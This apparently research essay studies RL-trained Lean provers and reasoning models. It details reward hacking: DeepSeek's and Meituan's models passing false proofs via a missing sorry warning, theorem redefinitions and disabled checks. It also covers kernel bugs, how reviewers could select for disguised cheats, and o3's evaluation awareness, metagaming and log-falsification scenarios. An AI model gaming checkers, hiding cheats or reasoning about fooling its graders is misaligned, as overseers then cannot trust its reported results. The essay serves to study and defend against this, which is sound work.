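Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this varies a lot from position to position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override the look-ahead, so a network can have a mechanism for finding a good move and still play a different one.

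These results make it plausible that AlphaProof's network looks ahead too. Its training also rewards predicting what a search would find, and it got much better at proving statements without search. Narrow training can evidently select for planning within a domain. The chess studies give no sign that such planning extends beyond that domain, even in a network that looks seven moves ahead.

### What nobody has tested

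Hubert and colleagues report no study of what AlphaProof's network represents internally, so we can only guess whether the network even looks ahead within a proof. No one appears to have checked whether a prover of this kind represents its own training process.

Researchers could use probes to test whether the network distinguishes statements that Gemini translated from those that people wrote, roughly as Ofria's organisms recognised the test inputs. They could also test whether the network tracks how likely the search is to run out of budget. Finding such information would not be alarming in itself, since the two kinds of statement probably differ in style. Researchers would then have to interfere with it, as Jenner and colleagues did, to see whether it affects which tactics the network proposes.

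We also don't know what happened to the general knowledge from pretraining. Long training on Lean may have erased it or left it unused. We don't know whether the network became better at planning outside mathematics, either. One could test this by taking copies from before and after reinforcement learning, training both briefly on an unrelated planning task, and seeing whether the later copy learns faster.

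Such comparisons need a prover with both versions available. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) identified only one widely benchmarked candidate, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. The paper used the two versions to study how reinforcement learning affects the variety of proofs, not self-representation. I expect a negative result on self-representation because so little of the training process reaches the network, but the experiment looks cheap enough to be worth doing.

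### Later provers

Several later provers, like AlphaProof, combine a policy, a value estimate and a tree search. *Aristotle* (2025) describes one from the company Harmonic that adds informal reasoning in ordinary language. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that it performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems. *NanoProof* (2026) presents an open prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's, and *REAP* uses a similar search. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that other provers dropped the explicit search and let the model reason at length instead. However, one of these, Kimina-Prover, has an extension that uses test-time reinforcement learning.

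AlphaProof became a tool for a more general system, AlphaProof Nexus, which Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) present in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. Agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro draft a proof with gaps. They can then call AlphaProof to fill individual gaps, as *OEIS Open* (2026) explains. The full system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AlphaProof is as narrow as before, but a general model decides what it works on, so AlphaProof's narrowness is little evidence that the full system is safe.

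General models may soon not need AlphaProof. A basic Nexus agent without it also solved all nine problems, though at greater cost on the hardest. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) then gave a cheap general model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a simple loop with feedback from Lean. On a sample of 100 conjectures with known solutions, it matched AlphaProof's 50 proofs at an estimated cost of less than $0.30 per problem.

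## Language models trained against Lean, and the flaws found in proof checkers

AlphaProof's network writes one tactic at a time and takes only the current state of the proof as input. Most other language-model provers write a whole Lean file, which can also import other files, define terms, change notation and run commands. Developers who train such a model have to decide which parts of the file it may write and what counts as a pass. DeepSeek and Meituan, two Chinese companies, left gaps in these rules, and their models learned to produce "proofs" that passed without proving the theorem.

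### A bug that looked like a skill

In April 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. To create training data, a general model planned each proof in ordinary language and wrote its main steps in Lean, putting the placeholder `sorry` wherever a step still needed a proof. A small prover model then filled in the missing proofs (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025). The team trained the new model on the finished proofs, then used a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, with 32 attempts at each of 256 problems per round. An attempt scored 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise.

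The large model solved 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The small model, run in a mode without written reasoning, solved 13 that the large one had missed. Ren and colleagues presented this as "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". They noted that the small model often used certain library tools for the sizes of sets that did not appear in the large model's proofs.

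Lean users became suspicious within a day. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a forum thread that Jiang (2025) started, one user pointed out that the two sample proofs in the report's appendix established almost nothing. Both relied on a tactic that searches the library for a theorem to finish the proof. If the tactic finds nothing, it inserts a `sorry`, and Lean should print a warning. In the version of Lean that DeepSeek used, the warning could fail to appear if the proof also went through a certain technical step, which those library tools happened to provide. One user rechecked all of DeepSeek's published solutions to MiniF2F and at first reported no problems, because that version of Lean gave no warning for the bad proof.

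Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three false proofs, one on MiniF2F and two by the small model on Putnam problems. A bug in Lean's front end, which reads the source file and reports errors, kept the false theorems from reaching the kernel. DeepSeek's software treated the lack of reported errors as success.

Rute had first called this a soundness bug. Another participant, Patrick Massot, objected that the term refers to the kernel, and that the main fault lay in a pipeline that never checked whether the kernel had accepted the proof. Massot was right about the term, and Rute dropped it. But Rute's concern was also reasonable, since most Lean users rely on its front end to find out whether a proof worked.

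There is little reason to think that the small model intended to cheat. It wrote the Putnam proofs without any reasoning that could reveal a plan, and human users routinely type the same tactic. A participant in the thread observed that a model has to write it only once to discover the exploit. If only one attempt in a group of 32 is accepted, it gets an advantage of √31, or about 5.6, so one lucky accident could have been enough to start the habit. False proofs earned the same reward as real ones, so the model had no incentive to distinguish them.

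The habit had not spread far by the time training ended. Only one of the published MiniF2F solutions used the tactic, although some participants thought it could have "solved" almost anything.

### More attempts, more false proofs

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) later measured how often the small model's accepted proofs were false. They ran the model on 659 Putnam problems, both with independent attempts and with a tree search over proof plans. For every accepted proof, they had Lean list the axioms it depends on, which exposes a hidden `sorry`.

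| Search and attempts per problem | Accepted | False | Left after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Independent attempts, 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

With independent attempts, quadrupling the budget produced five more accepted proofs, four of them false. This is roughly what we'd expect from repeated sampling once a model has solved most of the problems it can, since harder theorems don't make an exploit harder. Tree search did better, with nine genuine proofs among its 17 extra acceptances. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the false proofs to the search procedure, which seems wise because each row of results comes from a single run.

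The same audit found no false proofs from two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, which used the same checker. So a gap in the checker leads to false proofs only if the policy is reasonably likely to write the exploit, and DeepSeek's training had probably made its prover likely to do so.

The exploit also did not generalize to two physics benchmarks, where the small model rarely or never tried it and no false proof got through. According to the paper, this was because the model didn't know the physics library well enough to write the surrounding code the exploit needs. A model with a general intention to fool Lean would probably have made more attempts there, even if they failed.

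### LongCat-Flash-Prover's sudden improvement

Outsiders found DeepSeek's problem after the release. Meituan's case is more informative because the company found a much larger problem during training and went back to repair it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, their report on a 560-billion-parameter model released in March 2026. The model translates problems into Lean, breaks them into lemmas and proves them. It is an agent in the sense that it can call Lean, read the error messages and try again.

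The checker used in training tested whether Lean accepted the file and whether the theorem in it had the same wording as the one in the problem. The model could edit everything around the theorem because long proofs need helper lemmas and definitions. But a theorem's meaning depends on the text around it, so redefining one of its terms can make the claim trivial without changing its wording.

Around the 80th training step, the share of attempts that passed rose sharply. The team found that the model was cheating and sorted its methods into nine patterns, none of which required a flaw in Lean's kernel. Some changed what the theorem meant. Others added an unproved assumption, made Lean skip part of the file or turned off its safeguards.

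Meituan used a variant of GRPO, which gives heavy weight to rare successes and so could easily produce such a surge. A trick that changes the meaning of the claim can work on far more theorems than a good idea for a proof, so training would reinforce the trick on one problem after another. This can happen even when the problems are solvable. Meituan chose training problems that the model solved sometimes but not always, so most of them presumably had honest solutions.

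To repair the reward, the team wrote a parser that breaks a Lean file into its grammatical parts and compares them with the original problem to find signs of cheating. They added this as a third test and resumed training from step 80. They then compared the cheating model at step 100 with the repaired model at step 96 on 1,024 training problems.

| Tests passed | Cheating model | Repaired model |
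|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| The theorem also reads the same | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| The parser also finds no cheating | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The cheating model had 999 passes on the original two tests, against 702 for the repaired model, so a developer who looked only at the score would have kept the cheating model. But the parser rejected 713 of the 999 (71%), and the cheating model produced only 57% as many apparently honest proofs as the repaired one.

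The repair didn't eliminate cheating. The parser rejected 203 of the repaired model's 702 passes, or 29%, even though such files no longer earned a reward. Wang and colleagues give no matching figures for step 80, so we can't tell whether the new reward reduced cheating or just kept it from increasing. The repaired reward and the final count both relied on the same parser, so if the model learned a tenth trick that the parser misses, proofs using it would be among the 499 the parser accepted.

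Cheating in these ways requires a good knowledge of Lean but no knowledge of being in training. The paper analyses the false proofs but not the reasoning that led to them. LongCat-Flash-Prover, unlike DeepSeek's small model in its fast mode, reasons at length before it answers. Its reasoning from training steps 80 to 100 might show whether it ever described what it was doing as cheating, and whether it did so before or after the tricks became common.

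When the team later used the model in a tree search, they prompted it to report any theorem it judged unprovable and never to introduce false lemmas to force a contradiction. Similar instructions sharply reduced GPT-5's cheating on impossible programming tasks. The LongCat report doesn't measure how the prompt's instructions affected Lean proofs, but they at least give the model an honest option when it can't find a proof.

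### Did training on Lean improve general reasoning?

Wang and colleagues compared LongCat-Flash-Prover with Meituan's general reasoning model, LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, on eight benchmarks of ordinary mathematics, science and programming. The prover scored slightly lower on six and slightly higher on two. Its largest loss was 2.6 percentage points, on a mathematics competition, and its largest gain was 0.6 points. If heavy search against a checker produced general strategic reasoning, the prover might be expected to do better on these tasks too.

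This is some evidence against broad transfer, but it isn't very strong. Both models come from the same early base model, so the general model isn't simply the prover before its Lean training. The team also mixed general data into the prover's training to preserve its other abilities, which could hide gains or losses. None of the eight benchmarks measures situational awareness or planning in the world.

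The comparison also doesn't measure conduct. A model can become more willing to cheat on other tasks while its mathematics scores barely change. Separate experiments test whether learning to cheat a grader makes a model more willing to cheat elsewhere.

### Flaws in the proof checkers

DeepSeek's and Meituan's models bypassed the kernel. In 2026, AI systems also helped people find flaws in kernels themselves. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 helped find seven soundness bugs in Rocq, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped find one in Lean's kernel. These flaws are more serious than a missing warning because the component everyone relies on accepts a false result.

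Ramana Kumar, who co-wrote a proof checker called Candle, published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that passed both Lean and an older version of a second checker. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof relied on the kernel's mishandling of definitions in which a data type refers to itself from inside another type.

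Kumar had a commercial reason for the stunt. His new company uses Candle, which has been mathematically proved to work correctly. People who examined the disproof soon saw through it, and Claude could also spot the trick. But a false answer to a famous problem had still passed two checkers, and a second checker is supposed to prevent that.

A fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that appeared in September 2026 exploited a flaw in one of Lean's functions for handling text, not a bug in its kernel. The security company Trail of Bits found the flaw while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, as described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The function's compiled code gave a different answer from its logical definition. A proof that uses both answers reaches a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

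Lean lets a proof rely on compiled code only by adding an extra axiom, so listing the proof's axioms shows whether it does this. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory fault about three hours after the report and fixed the disagreement within five days.

### Being able to find a flaw and being inclined to use it

In these cases, people looked for flaws and used models to help. The results are good evidence that 2026 models can find bugs in kernels, but they don't show that a model would exploit a bug when nobody had asked it to find one.

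The two training cases are evidence of a tendency to cheat. Nobody asked DeepSeek's or Meituan's models to do so, and the reward was enough to produce it. But the flaws they used were easy to exploit without understanding how a kernel works. One was a common tactic with a missing warning, and the other was a file that the model was free to edit.

It would be worrying if a model discovered a kernel bug during training and kept using it because doing so earned reward. Some people suspect this may already have happened. OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and it isn't clear to outsiders whether people found them all deliberately or whether some first appeared as reward hacking.

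Training problems with no honest solution would make this more likely, and Lean datasets contain such problems. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, many of them duplicates. They found 398 flaws that a machine could confirm, including false statements, statements with contradictory assumptions and unsound axioms. They also picked 20 statements that nobody could prove as written, and corrected them. Two provers solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two.

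These datasets mostly serve to test models. Developers usually produce training problems by automatic translation and in much larger numbers, so many of those are probably false too. DeepSeek and Meituan both chose training problems that their models could already solve sometimes, which should remove most false statements if the software that decides what counts as solved is sound.

### Comparator and better kernels

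Lean's manual recommends a tool called Comparator for untrusted proofs, and it addresses the kind of gap Meituan left. Comparator checks the exported proof term against a trusted copy of the theorem, so the file's own definitions can't change what has to be proved. Unlike Meituan's parser, it doesn't need a list of known tricks. It also allows only a conservative set of axioms, which rules out the fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

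Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that Comparator wouldn't address the bug behind DeepSeek's false proofs. This seems to conflict with Rute's account, in which the false theorems never entered Lean's record of proved results. If Rute is right, there would be no proof to export, and Comparator should reject the submission. The bug is fixed in newer versions of Lean.

Comparator can't check whether the trusted statement is the one people meant, and a proof that exploits a kernel bug can still pass. Running several independently written kernels helps with the second problem because different programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake, though they can still share a misunderstanding. Lean's logic has no complete mathematical description apart from what its kernel accepts, so someone writing another kernel may have to copy the original's behaviour, including its mistakes. This may partly explain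 why the Collatz disproof passed two checkers.

A more ambitious defence is a verified kernel, which comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs. Mario Carneiro and others are building one for Lean, called lean4lean. The nested definitions that Kumar exploited are among the last parts they have to formalise. They are verifying the kernel in Lean itself, so a soundness bug in Lean could in principle undermine the verification if it affected that particular proof. Another project translates Lean's complicated definitions into simpler ones so that a verified kernel for a simpler logic can check the result.

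These checks are more useful during training than after it. DeepSeek could remove false proofs from its published scores afterwards, but training had already reinforced the habit of producing them. A contributor to Rute's thread advised laboratories to use the safest available checker in training, even though it would slow training down. Meituan's experience supports this advice. Its team noticed the surge early and had to discard only about 20 steps, whereas a company that discovered the cheating after release might have to repeat most of a training run.

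### The September 2026 wager

Two specialists in formal methods disagree about whether all this will be enough, and in September 2026 they bet $256 on it, to go to a charity of the winner's choice. One of them wins if, within a year, someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator but takes experts at least 48 hours to recognise as flawed. The proof counts only if at least two experienced Lean programmers have spent some time examining and discussing it. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the formal statement.

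The person betting that this will happen has worked in both computer security and formal methods. He argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train on Lean, that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and that nobody should expect Lean to be an exception. He has also learned from security work that attacks can come from places nobody thought to defend. For example, an innocent-looking tactic might corrupt the computer's memory, and people are bad at spotting tricks in deliberately misleading code.

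His opponent, who writes and reviews the code that extends Lean, agrees with much of this. He expects more soundness bugs, and he expects some capable model to exploit them. But he is betting that experts will detect the exploits, which he argues tend to be brittle, because Lean gives them many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. For instance, when someone tried to write the bad definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, Lean reported an error before the definition reached the kernel. Experts can also study the exported proof without running any code the attacker wrote. He adds that making an AI more capable doesn't create new places in Lean to hide an exploit.

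Formal proofs can be too long for people to read in a reasonable time. According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and reading it in 48 hours would mean getting through 75 lines a second. If a sound kernel has checked a proof, reviewers don't have to read all of it, but they still have to read the theorem's statement and every definition it depends on. This is easy for a famous conjecture in standard terms and much harder for a theorem about a large piece of software.

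The sceptic seems more likely to win. Within a year, a false proof would have to be interesting enough to attract experts, pass Comparator and then withstand two days of scrutiny. Lean users identified DeepSeek's false proofs in about a day, although those were short and had never been checked with Comparator. If the sceptic loses, a mistaken statement in a long proof seems a more plausible cause than a kernel bug.

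If it does happen, it would not necessarily be a sign of serious misalignment, though the bettors agree that it would. A person could have asked a model to produce the false proof, or everyone involved could have made an honest mistake about the statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention that the prover Aristotle solved a problem posed by Erdős in a weaker form than he had intended. Nobody noticed the mistranslation until Aristotle found a trivial proof, and nothing about the episode suggests deception.

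### Could training against Lean produce skilled deceivers?

The bettors also argue that if a company trains a model until it can beat both Lean's kernel and the AI monitors that check for cheating, that model will probably be able to fool many people as well. They consider this risk esoteric but potentially significant.

Whether training encourages a model to disguise false proofs depends largely on whether the monitors affect the reward. If the kernel alone decides the reward, the model gets nothing extra for making a false proof look honest. A person who opened the file would have noticed many of LongCat-Flash-Prover's cheats immediately.

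Suppose a reviewer, either a person or another AI, reads every accepted proof, and the developers give a score of 0 to any it recognises as a cheat. In a group of eight attempts at a theorem, six fail honestly and two cheat, and the reviewer catches one of the two. The undetected cheat receives an advantage of +2.65, while the detected one receives −0.38, the same as the honest failures. Over many rounds, training removes the cheats the reviewer can recognise and reinforces the rest. This can happen without anyone intending to produce a deceptive model, just as Ofria didn't intend to produce organisms that evaded his test.

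Selection for disguised cheats is strongest on theorems that the model can't prove, because an honest proof earns the same reward. The skill it rewards may also stay narrow, since hiding an odd definition in 10,000 lines of Lean is different from lying convincingly to a colleague. The skill seems more likely to carry over to other tasks if the model reasons in ordinary language about what the reviewer will notice than if it has only learned a few tricks.

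Developers can avoid most of this pressure by leaving the reviewer's verdicts out of the reward. When the reviewer finds a cheat, they can stop training, fix the checker and go back to a version of the model from before the cheating began. Meituan did roughly this, but its fix was a parser that checks for known kinds of cheating, so a disguised cheat that gets past the parser would still be rewarded. Comparing the exported proof with a trusted statement would leave fewer ways to cheat, but only if the kernel is sound.

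## What reasoning models learn from checkable rewards besides mathematics and code

Meituan mixed general data into its Lean training, so we can't learn much from its results about what checkable rewards do on their own. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek published in January 2025, is a cleaner case. DeepSeek took a pretrained language model and rewarded it for answers that a program could check, without giving it worked examples of how to reason. The model still learned to reason at length, and many developers have since copied the method.

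Training on checkable rewards matters for agency if it also gives a model planning skills that carry over to other tasks or makes the model more aware that someone is grading it.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report, describes training that started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. A short prompt instructed the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Each step of GRPO training used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek estimates that renting the chips would have cost $202,000.

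The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags properly. A program compared final answers in mathematics with stored ones and ran tests on code. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, and it avoided learned judges because models had learned to exploit them in long training runs. This kind of answer check is closer to a flag check than to Lean's kernel because it ignores the reasoning. On multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, a blind guess is right between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

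Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the hardest level of MATH, a standard benchmark, it rose from about 55% to 90%.

The model's reasoning also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", and found they became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls one use of the word an "aha moment". But DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, so some of the late spike may just reflect the higher limit.

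Nobody rewarded the model for writing "wait", but the habit could still spread. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model rechecks its work in eight of 16 attempts and gets four of those right, but gets only two of the other eight right. The attempts with rechecking then get an average advantage of about +0.26 and the others about −0.26, so training makes rechecking more common. It would do the same for any other habit that tends to accompany accepted answers, including habits the developers don't want.

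### Did training add anything new?

DeepSeek's explanation for R1-Zero's reasoning is that pretraining let the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones. The pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and so presumably many written-out solutions. It also included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, which may have passed on some of those models' knowledge.

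In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training teaches models new reasoning. They gave base models and their trained versions up to 1,024 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If it does, the trained models should still solve more problems than the base models when both get many attempts.

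It usually wasn't. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on.

| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on single attempts but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. On the 30 AIME 2024 problems, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. Programming results were similar, though in one block of problems the trained model solved one that the base model had missed.

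A model with hundreds of attempts can guess a numerical answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of six such problems, and the trained model for four of six. Programming tests are also very hard to pass by guessing. Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already reach. Learning from a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve.

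These training runs were small. The 450 steps in the table used about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero. Some of the early gain may also have come just from tidier answers, because the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text.

### The replies to Yue and colleagues

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the measure is biased against training. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, the chance that it fails 256 times in a row is (7/8)^256, or about one in 700 trillion. More training on that problem can't improve the 256-attempt score, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower its score on other problems. Most of a normal training run is spent on problems like this.

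Their experiments fit this explanation. Some problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number became unsolvable later. Between the 5th and 20th passes over the training data, success on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts. When they updated the model only on problems with no observed success, its success rate with 256 attempts exceeded the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

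This is good evidence that a model can make real gains even when its total falls, but weaker evidence that those gains are new abilities, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all of the first 256.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the most convincing reply in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They wrote puzzles based on an old Flash game about factories that sort robots, and invented a programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen either in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model never succeeded within 128 attempts. Training it with a reward of 1 for a fully correct program and 0 otherwise did not improve it, because every attempt scored 0.

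They then gave partial credit for each test passed. This improved the partial scores for about 100 steps, but fully correct programs remained extremely rare. From there they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The model solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, then suddenly learned to solve nearly all of them.

Other studies suggest the same. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), *ProRL*, a study of prolonged training, found that some difficult tasks became solvable while progress on others levelled off. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) added easier versions of the tasks a model had always failed, after which it learned to solve the harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both single-attempt and 256-attempt scores in three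 families of models, but it used a teacher's guidance, which brings in outside knowledge.

More computation alone therefore doesn't reliably expand what a model can do. The model also seems to need a series of partial successes to learn from, which a test suite can supply more easily than a kernel that only accepts or rejects a whole proof. Even then, a developer may get little warning from the score before the model improves sharply. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that reward can stay near zero for a long time and then rise rapidly as the model masters the task. A developer watching only the reward would see almost no progress for hundreds of steps before that rise.

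Studies of the internals of trained models have also had mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were statistically indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly present at the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers the model gave but not how it internally represented errors in arithmetic reasoning. The two papers could both be right, since they measured different things.

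The dispute matters less for safety than it seems to, because greater reliability can make an agent dangerous even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right. If a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. Raising its success rate to 95% per step would let it finish more than a third of the time, without teaching it any step it couldn't already do. This matters for an agent acting in the world because it often gets only one attempt.

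### Transfer to other tasks

DeepSeek also made an ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base model. Comparing it with R1-Zero gives a rough idea of what checkable rewards improved and what they left undeveloped.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| FRAMES (questions about long documents) | 73.3% | 82.3% |
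| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 42.0% | 43.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 12.2% |
| IF-Eval (instructions about format) | 86.1% | 46.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 70.0% | 24.7% |

The FRAMES result is the best sign of transfer, because the training questions were mostly short. R1-Zero never had the chat training that teaches the skills in the last three rows, so its low scores there don't show that the training it did have damaged it, but what it learned about reasoning did not make it a capable assistant.

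In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues tested over 20 open-weight reasoning models, all strong in mathematics, on other reasoning tasks, including science, programming and agent planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation. They measured how far each model's mathematical gains carried over with a "Transferability Index". Only some models transferred their gains, so a high mathematics score is a poor guide to general ability. It is hard to say why the models differed in this way, because models from different developers differ in many ways besides their mathematical training.

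Controlled experiments suggest that what models learn transfers best to tasks that resemble the ones they trained on. Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball. The models did fairly well when collisions became more frequent, and when a problem combined a rotating box with rotating objects after they had learned each separately. They did much worse when a problem required a different kind of insight, such as noticing that a special starting position makes the motion repeat.

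Combining skills is less reliable in mathematics. In *OMEGA* (2025), trained models often scored above 69% on each of two skills but usually failed when a problem required both, and they scored near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that success depends on earlier examples. Reinforcement learning helped models that had already seen two-part problems handle longer chains, but it did not improve models that hadn't seen them, even though they had all the separate skills.

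The 2026 survey likewise reports that reasoning learned from checkable rewards helps much less with general questions than with checkable ones. It suggests that studies often disagree because some base models already suit the target task better than others. None of these results suggests that training on mathematics produces a general planner, although most of the controlled experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

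### How often models think about being tested

Measurements of situational awareness are more worrying. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied a part of o3's training that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. In 2025 they reported that the model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of being in an alignment test in 2% of attempts at such tests at an early checkpoint and 20.6% at a late one.

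OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines this rise in detail. OpenAI had not trained the model on alignment tests during this period. The model never mentioned alignment testing on capability tests, so it wasn't just mentioning it everywhere. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that goes beyond the scenario in the prompt, and found that it increased on both kinds of test.

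In a scenario where the model could falsify a log, metagaming became steadily more common while its reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase. The model also acted on its guesses, for example by searching its environment for a grader it assumed was there. It increasingly used odd words for whatever was judging it, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard".

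Incentives also affected how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. In one scenario, OpenAI told the model that it was being evaluated and that a high score would block its deployment. Such reasoning increased considerably over training. There was no such increase when a low score would block deployment instead. This difference looks more like the result of reasoning about consequences than a verbal tic.

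As this reasoning spread, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about as high in many of the alignment scenarios. But successful reward hacking remained very rare during training, so a model can learn to think about its grader without often cheating it. Checkable rewards may encourage such thinking because it sometimes helps a model write programs that pass hidden tests. If so, a sound kernel and a clearly stated theorem should encourage it less, since guessing what the grader checks for won't make an invalid proof valid. These studies didn't test that prediction, and OpenAI's training may have included rewards that weren't mechanical.

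A model's written reasoning can also become a less reliable record of what it is thinking. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming in the log scenario fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the safety training worked as intended or the model stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

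### Which stage of training adds test awareness?

Outsiders can study this in OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers published checkpoints from every stage of training. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave the checkpoints 444 harmful requests, eight times each, and used another model to flag reasoning that mentioned a possible test.

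At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2% of OLMo's reasoning mentioned a possible test. The rate was much higher after the next stage, in which OLMo imitated example responses written by DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. R1 mentioned a possible test in 21% of its responses to a large sample of safety-related prompts, so OLMo probably copied much of its awareness from R1. Training on pairs of better and worse responses then sharply reduced the rate, perhaps because even the better responses mentioned tests only 8% of the time.

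The last training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, increased the rate of test awareness by about half on average and by 2 to 2.5 times on one benchmark. That is strong evidence that the stage amplifies test awareness, but the model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 to talk about tests.

Alignment training, as well as training on checkable rewards, can make a model more aware that it is being evaluated. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that some of the training meant to make o3 safer had at least doubled this awareness.

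### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The study measured behaviour because a model can think about what its grader rewards and then ignore it. In one example, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 after a stray block of data in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers.

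Models may distrust a claim like this in a prompt, so the team changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of it on made-up articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the team calculated

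grader gap = rate of the style when the grader favors it − rate when the leadership favors it.

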